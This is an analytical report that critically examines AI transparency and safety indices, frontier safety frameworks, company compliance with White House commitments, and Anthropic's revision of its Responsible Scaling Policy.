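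Companies gave several reasons for not disclosing information. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 indicators. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. One company that declined to take part considered this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses, but the top three companies all do so. Security concerns did not stop eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, from describing how they protect their model weights from theft.

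IBM scored on all 34 upstream indicators, which shows that a company can disclose this information. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide variation among companies that withholding it is largely a choice. That is probably right, but IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing than Google would. IBM put the cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and a company with a far more expensive model may have more reason to keep its details private. The developers that disclose least about computing power are those whose models probably used the most.

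### How much of the fall from 58 to 40 is real?

The HAI article presents the 2025 result as a decline in transparency, with the caveat that the criteria had changed. Wan and colleagues list four possible reasons for the lower average: changes in the indicators, changes in the companies assessed, changes in how the reports were prepared, and real changes in what companies disclosed. They also compare the nine companies in both editions, seven of which scored lower in 2025.

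| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | about 55 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

Changes in the list of companies account for 11 or 12 points of the 17-point drop. The five developers that left had averaged roughly 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies that stayed lost only 5 or 6 points on average.

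Reports written by the companies also scored higher in 2025, averaging 54 points, compared with 25 for those written by the researchers. A company can include unpublished information in its own report, such as an organisation chart, but companies that decline to write reports may also be more secretive in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on things a company must already have made public, such as its terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so the method of reporting probably explains a good part of the difference in totals. Since the researchers wrote the reports for all four newcomers, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of adding those companies from the effect of the method.

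Among the nine returning companies, Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's 37-point fall accounts for most of the group's net loss, and part of it reflects a real change, because the company's flagship model went from public to private weights. The other seven companies wrote their own reports in both years. Their average fell by less than 2 points because gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer nearly offset losses at the other five.

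The effect of the revised list of indicators on scores is unknown. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 changed and 55 were new. Some became harder to meet. A company could once score with any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for late in training. Others became easier, such as one that required only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. To measure the net effect, someone would have to score the same reports against both lists.

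The best evidence of a real decline is that companies withheld facts they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. It also once described how automated systems and human reviewers caught misuse and how it warned or banned offenders, but in 2025 it offered only one line about a model refusing to generate certain images. AI21 stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. Some leading developers, especially Meta and OpenAI, clearly became less open, but the 17-point fall greatly overstates the change among the companies that appear in both editions.

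The rise from 37 to 58 the year before needs the same caution. Both editions used the same indicators, but the list of developers changed, and in 2024 the developers submitted their own reports for the first time.

### Truth and safety

The scorers usually have only the company's word for unpublished facts, so a score is not evidence that the company's answers are true. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, for example, IBM stated that it trained its Granite 3.0 8B model on 768 Nvidia H100 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. But 768 chips running for 120 days would supply about 2.2 million chip-hours. There may be an innocent explanation, such as pauses between stages of training, though the scorers awarded the points without one.

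A score also does not show that disclosure made anything safer. IBM earned a point by disclosing that it had no mechanism for detecting content generated by its Granite models. Awarding that point is reasonable in a transparency index, because a customer benefits from knowing that a safeguard is missing, but it would make no sense in an index that tries to measure safety practice, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

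The total score can also mislead readers interested mainly in severe risks. OpenAI scored 8% on the indicators about acquiring data but 80% on those about safeguards built into the model. IBM and OpenAI each got one point for risk evaluation, although IBM's answer gave scores for matters such as explicit content, violence and leaks of personal information, while the risk categories OpenAI listed for o3 included biological weapons and cyberattacks.

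### Whether companies write to the indicators

In 2025 the researchers gave companies a sample answer for every indicator, and Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of the samples. IBM sometimes copied the wording too. The sample on water consumption begins "Our model yielded an estimate of 20 ML water", and IBM's answer begins the same way, with 2.1 in place of 20. Its answer to indicator 9, on instructions to data workers, includes the words "refer to question 9 above". IBM received the point because it had already stated under indicator 8 that it acquired no new data from human workers.

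Copying a template does no harm if the facts are real and useful, and standard answers make companies easier to compare. IBM's report contains information that few rivals give, including the name of the outside firm that had access to its training data during an audit for ISO 42001 certification. IBM also has a commercial reason to score well, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises its score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the runner-up. The greater danger is that a company will answer the index's 100 questions carefully and disclose little else.

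There is fairly good evidence that the index has led developers to disclose new information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that developers disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators on average. The 2024 reports mark whether each disclosure is new. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, the size of the training data is labelled "No", meaning that it was not new. For AI21, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for roughly half of all points. Developers disclosed this information in reports that the researchers had requested, so it is stronger evidence of the index's influence than a rise in scores alone would be. Bommasani and colleagues claim only that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement, since a company might have published some of the information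 anyway. Some of the new disclosures were modest, such as statements by several companies that they did not use human labour to create training data.

Not all of these gains lasted. AI21 reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, then withheld all three figures for its 2025 flagship. The share of developers that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers can still score a company that refuses, as they did with xAI, but only on what it has already published. They expected the next edition to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

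## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index grades AI companies from A+ to F on how they manage the risks of their models. Unlike the Foundation Model Transparency Index, it assesses safety practices as well as disclosure. The fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. It wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

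### How the panel reaches a grade

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. The table shows what each domain covers and how Anthropic, the highest scorer, did.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
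| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures and treats severe risks, and who is responsible | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models, incident reports, voluntary pledges, lobbying | B+ | 3.3 |

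The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026, mainly from company documents, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company a 34-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true.

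Seven outside experts volunteered to grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford; Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China; and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise, gives each company one letter per domain, and decides how much each indicator matters. Written scales define the grades. In governance, for example, a B means defined roles with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency, and an F means no credible accountability framework.

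The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers and averages them. If three reviewers gave a company B, B- and C+ in one domain, its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3) / 3 = 2.67. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so existential safety, which has four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, which has ten.

Anthropic's six letter grades average 2.55 (15.3 / 6), but its published score is 2.66. The institute probably averages exact domain scores and rounds them down to letters only for publication. If so, the 2.67 in the example would appear as a C+, although it is closer to a B- (2.7). If Anthropic's exact domain scores were all just below the next letter up, its overall score would be almost 2.90, so 2.66 is consistent with the letters. Nobody outside the institute can check further, because it keeps the individual reviewers' grades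 confidential.

### Grades and trends

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
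| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

According to the Future of Life Institute, a panel of seven assessed six companies in six domains for the first edition, in November 2024. Two more editions followed in July and December 2025. The 2026 edition added Mistral, kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use. Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Some of the decline may be due to the new indicators, since both concern harm, and some to a change in the panel, which Trager had just joined.

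Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the boundary, and the institute's results chapter lists it as a C+ in the text and a C in the table. If all seven experts graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade in that domain by a full letter, its overall score would rise by about 0.024, roughly enough to restore the C+. With fewer graders, the effect would be larger. Z.ai and Alibaba are only 0.01 apart. Larger gaps, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta, would remain even if any one reviewer changed their mind.

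Existential safety is the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI, and gave them credit mostly for publishing safety research and supporting outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Among five other companies, only Alibaba had any, with four. Four of the five companies that answered the survey said they had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable, but the panel gave two of them, Meta and Z.ai, an F.

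### Legal structure and the power to stop a release

One of the four governance indicators covers a company's legal structure. For six of the nine companies, the evidence given to reviewers is little more than the words "for-profit company".

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, can choose a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement. OpenAI's business also became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the group. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 but still claimed to be one in court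 a year later.

These are all formal powers, and the evidence contains no example of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation using them to question or delay a release. The entries for both companies largely repeat text from the 2025 editions.

Reviewers were more critical when they considered who can stop a release, which the index covers under safety frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, whose existence earned the company a point in the transparency index. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over such decisions and that xAI has no defined decision-maker. They rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed, partly because it names a responsible officer and commits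 the company to outside reviews.

### Whistleblowing

The other three governance indicators cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their full policies.

The institute's staff judged the quality of each policy by scoring it from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn largely from international standards. They gave 0 wherever they found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored above 1.0. All nine companies got 0 for measuring how well their systems work and for having an outsider certify them.

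The survey asked which concerns each policy explicitly covers. OpenAI selected breaches of its safety framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns, but lost points for not selecting misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public. Anthropic selected all of these concerns. An OpenAI employee who believed that the company had misled an outside assessor would therefore have less explicit protection.

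OpenAI also objected to a question about which forms of retaliation its policy names. It replied that the law already treats dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as retaliation, so the policy's general ban covers them. The institute gave OpenAI full marks on that point.

Reviewers looked at each company's record as well as its policy, so a good policy did not guarantee a good grade. Meta's D+ reflects its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. An arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Reviewers also cited retaliation complaints at Google, but these are weaker evidence. One complaint in the file came from a sales employee whose claims a tribunal judge had dismissed, and Google disputes another, from an engineer who protested against the company's military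 work for Israel.

A lack of retaliation reports is even harder to grade. The institute found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and reviewers disagreed about whether that deserved credit. All three got an F for governance. Alibaba got a D-, although the institute records that it dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Alibaba's published code of ethics bans retaliation, which may explain its higher grade.

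### Incident reports and lobbying

Anthropic earned its best grade, a B+, for information sharing. It is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and a detailed account of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only an account of intended behaviour, and xAI publishes only some of its instructions. The other six publish neither.

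The companies' commitments to report danger vary more than their grades suggest. The survey asked whether a written policy requires the company to notify outside authorities if tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments where this would help safety, wording too loose for an auditor to identify a breach. Anthropic has a procedure for identifying serious incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines. OpenAI still has legal duties, since California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

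OpenAI regularly publishes reports on how it has disrupted malicious use of its products, and the institute lists nine since February 2024. The reports usefully name hostile groups and describe their methods, but they mostly concern other people's misconduct. An audit of the company would also need information about its own failures, such as a safeguard that did not work or a test that staff skipped.

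Reviewers also graded lobbying, and found a gap between what some leaders say about risk and what their companies do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, often warns about the dangers of AI, while industry groups that represent Google have opposed safety bills in California and Illinois. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, but its co-founder Greg Brockman helped set up a political fund that opposes what it calls burdensome regulation. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly.

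The reviewers' criticism was not always easy to match with their evidence. They faulted OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, but the entry for that bill reads "No public stance". The same page includes a letter in which OpenAI urged the state's governor to align California's rules with federal and international ones instead of adding its own. Opposition is a reasonable but not certain interpretation of that letter.

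### Retreats from promises to pause

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. According to the findings chapter, Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated.

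OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, eight months before the edition of the index that gave the company a C+. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026.

Reviewers argued that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom, because each company can cite the others as a reason to relax. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Hassabis has also expressed support for a pause, but each on the condition that several well-funded developers in different countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms that others can verify. A pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals carried on, but the institute points out that none of these proposals defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

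The finding that companies changed their promises is one of the index's better-supported findings, because outsiders can confirm it by comparing two versions of a published policy. Whether the companies would have kept the old promises is harder to know, because that would require internal records of how close each company came to pausing and what its leaders decided.

The institute's summary also makes the panel sound more united than the detailed findings do. According to the summary, "reviewers" argue that the retreat by all four companies has "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the detailed findings this is one reviewer's comment about Anthropic. In the summary, panelists also judge four companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", but in the detailed findings those words come from one reviewer's verdict on Anthropic's plan.

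### Military use

The index added military use as an indicator in 2026. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026. Its evidence clearly supports this for three of them. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and contractors that November, and Google deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. The entry for Anthropic begins with a partnership to supply intelligence and defence agencies in November 2024 and lists no earlier ban.

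Reviewers explicitly weighed military work in their comments on only one company, Anthropic, which they criticized for "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link to an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 175 people in February 2026. Press reports suggested that the strike may have involved a targeting system containing Anthropic's Claude model. When the institute stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military was still investigating. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later told an interviewer that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

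Those red lines forbid mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed any lawful use, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. Reviewers praised the limits, and Anthropic still got the highest grade for current harms, a B-. The Minab case shows that an outside panel can establish little about military use, because reviewers with press reports cannot know how a customer used the model if the company's own chief executive does not.

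The findings chapter also wrongly attributes to xAI a commitment to military AI "without ideological constraints". The institute's evidence sheet attributes those words to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, in an announcement about the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

### An advocacy group as examiner

The most obvious objection to the index is that its publisher has taken a side. The institute responds that outside experts, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, assign the grades, and that it publishes the evidence they used. This is a real safeguard, but the institute still picks the panel, selects the indicators, gathers the evidence and scores the whistleblowing policies itself. Some panelists are also campaigners. Reviewers with no financial ties to the companies may still not be neutral about AI risk, and the institute accepts that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably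 shape their judgments".

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators favour companies that cooperate with the institute or agree with it. One covers whether a company answered the survey, and the other whether it endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The endorsement indicator appears to have had little effect. Z.ai got a D although its chief executive was the only company leader to sign, and Anthropic got a B+ without a signature from its leadership.

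A deeper problem is that the index grades disclosure and lobbying together. To earn an A for information sharing, a company must publicly advocate stronger safety standards in legislation. A company that disclosed everything but sincerely believed a bill was badly written would fall short. Readers who share the institute's view of regulation may find this reasonable, but others would want separate grades.

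Answering the survey probably helps a company. The five that answered took the top five places. Google's whistleblowing policy scored 5.6, largely because the company described it in the survey. Mistral also states that it has a formal policy, but it did not answer and scored 0.5. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and got an F for governance. But the companies that answered also tend to publish more and have larger safety teams, so the survey explains only part of the gap. Answering can also draw criticism. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its latest model only after many of its own staff were using it, and the institute then recommended that it assess risks earlier.

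The published evidence also contains mistakes that a careful audit should have caught. The sheet on past incidents cites a survey response from Alibaba as evidence that the company runs emergency drills and has tested its ability to withdraw a faulty model. Alibaba did not respond to the survey, and the text matches Z.ai's answers. In the survey appendix, OpenAI's column contains an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that is identical to Google's. Reviewers received the evidence sheets before grading, so the Alibaba error could have affected a grade, but this can't be checked while individual grades and the reasons for them remain confidential.

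## Checking published principles against conduct

The Future of Life Institute's panel could tell that companies had weakened their pledges because both versions are public. Other researchers without inside access have used such evidence more systematically, judging a company against a text it has published or signed, such as a safety framework or a pledge to a government. A company can hardly object to a standard it wrote or accepted, but it can choose loose wording and change the standard later.

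### What twelve safety frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) examined what twelve companies commit to in their frameworks. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework by comparing its text with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but did not check whether the companies kept their commitments.

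The researchers used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A bare mention earns 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps earns 50%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. They excluded model cards and research papers, partly because these may describe something a company did only once. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can dispute them.

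Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. A framework that copied the best passage on every criterion would score 51%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the low scores matter less than the reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework.

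One reason for the low scores is that companies rarely define how much risk is too much, and none scored as high as 25% on this. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define the phrase. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse. But neither company states how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped. As an example of a complete limit, Stelling and colleagues give a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. That probability would be very hard to estimate, but different assessors would at least know they were estimating the same thing.

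Most of the frameworks also leave pausing development to the developer's discretion. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both loosened some promises.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new threat models | The safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
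| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A threshold for AI that substantially speeds it up "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Outside experts will test safeguards | Outside experts may receive unredacted versions of publications |
| xAI | The company will notify law enforcement "immediately" | The company "may notify" law enforcement |

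Neither company clearly explained these changes. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company can simplify its public wording while improving its internal practice, but outsiders cannot tell when this has happened. xAI made another change that looks worse, dropping the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version, published in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

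Stelling and colleagues also conclude that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The problem seems narrower than that, because they gave nine of the twelve companies at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Most companies therefore have a stated procedure, but the frameworks seldom show whether anyone can overrule the executives. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group or act without it, although the board can reverse their decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to run the process or to challenge it. Google DeepMind mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

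The scores cover only text, so a company can score well without doing what it promises. G42 got 90% for promising annual external audits, and that score doesn't depend on whether the audits take place. Companies outside the five leading developers scored best on 24 of the 65 criteria. They may have better ideas, but they may also face less pressure to do what they have written.

### Sixteen companies and their pledges to the White House

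*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to compare AI companies' promises with their public conduct. It covers eight commitments that the White House announced in July 2023. Seven companies signed first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The researchers used excerpts from the original text to divide the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored all 16 companies on each. They adapted their method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which two of the four researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on.

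Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so the agreement was only moderate. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as one to "protect children" that doesn't explain what would count.

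OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average was 53%. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermark audio and images, or record their origin | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
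| Research risks to society and protect users | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by simulating attacks and misuse | 35% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives two different scores for Palantir, a data analytics company. The abstract and introduction give an average of 17% for protecting model weights, and the introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points. The results section gives 23%, and the tables show Palantir with all three points, which accounts for the whole difference. Protecting weights has the lowest average either way, but the paper's statement that no company got full marks for it is true only if Palantir got none.

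A zero means that the researchers' search found no sufficient public document. The company may have broken the commitment, or kept it and published nothing. Wang and colleagues explain this and point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Even so, they write in their abstract that companies "demonstrate systemically poor performance" on protecting weights, when their evidence shows only that most companies published nothing adequate about it.

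The scoring was more generous for commitments that did not apply, but not consistently. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images but still got the watermarking points. Some signatories do little model development and so have few weights to protect, yet they got zero for protecting them. Part of the gap between the top and bottom rows therefore comes from the scoring. Among the eight companies that did make audio or image models, the average for watermarking was 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

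Points can also be misleading because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scoring also had no baseline, so a company that already tested its models before July 2023 could earn the same points as one that started because of its pledge.

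### What a missing document can show

A company's silence about a promise is stronger evidence that it didn't keep the promise if a company that had kept it would have said so publicly. A reward for reporting weaknesses works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that offers one has a strong reason to advertise it. A company that protects its model weights well may keep the details quiet because they could help a thief.

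A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of all companies keep each promise, and those that break it publish nothing. If 90% of the companies with a reward scheme publish it, a silent company has only a 9% chance of having one (0.05 / 0.55). If only 20% of the companies with good weight security publish anything about it, a silent company has a 44% chance of having it (0.40 / 0.90), close to the 50% an assessor would have assumed before looking. Wang and colleagues would give the silent company a zero in both cases.

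An auditor relying on public evidence should therefore report "not shown" separately from "not done". Finding a breach requires positive evidence, such as a document, a witness or an event that is incompatible with the promise. The exception is a promise to publish something by a certain time, which a company breaks if it has published nothing by then. Stelling and colleagues mention such a case, in which xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share test results. xAI could reply that the framework was still a draft, but the model card's absence could be confirmed without access to the company's files.

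Companies could remove much of the uncertainty with little effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it did about each part. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its pledges with its actions, though it decides for itself what counts as fulfilling one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The framework that earned Anthropic the top score from SaferAI lasted nine months. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". This commitment dated back to the policy's first version in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, Anthropic committed in that version to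 pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always allowed the company to loosen its safety commitments. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Its board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

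Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the previous version on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready | Use temporary measures that are equally protective. If that fails, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security meets the standard | Delay highly capable models in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
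| What counts as safe enough | Written standards, detailed for the lower levels and largely undefined for the higher ones | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| Future improvements | Define the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Regular reporting | Summaries of risk assessments when a model goes on sale | A risk report every three to six months, with external review in some cases |

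Anthropic would delay if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. "Highly capable" means, for now, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong case for its safety, until Anthropic's own case matched theirs. The policy contains no promise to delay when a close rival is careless, the situation that the footnote in version 2.2 covered.

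Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for revising its policy. First, its tests were ambiguous, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the highest safeguards, including protection against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy. In the new text, Anthropic adds that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

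Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, makes a stronger case for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), though he was giving his own views. He credits the old policy with getting staff across the company to work on safeguards against misuse, but thinks rigid promises can lead people to follow the letter of a rule at the expense of more useful work. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He knew of no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

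Critics called this a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. In his view, fixed safety levels were meant to make Anthropic keep its commitments even when that became expensive, or else admit that it had not. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to make a good argument, but it also judges whether it has done so. He adds that executives must still approve releases, but no condition fixed in advance would automatically block a release or force them to refuse it.

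There is no public evidence that Anthropic breached version 2.2. The policy allowed amendments, and no public record shows that training continued after a model met the conditions for a pause. But the critics are right that an assurance disappeared, and the timing supports them, since the company dropped the promise when it expected to have to keep it fairly soon. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The fairest description is that Anthropic withdrew a promise before anyone could test it. An auditor who compared each version only with conduct while it was in force could find full compliance and miss this withdrawal, the most important event, so an audit report should also record changes to the policy.

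Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic was more open about its change than xAI or Google DeepMind. Outsiders can check the amendment against the old rules. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to update the public text "before any changes take effect" and to record the differences in a changelog. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so it met the first requirement only if it published the text before the changes took effect that day. The new wording allows publication on the same day. The changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a summary. Anthropic's list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, which changed the most.

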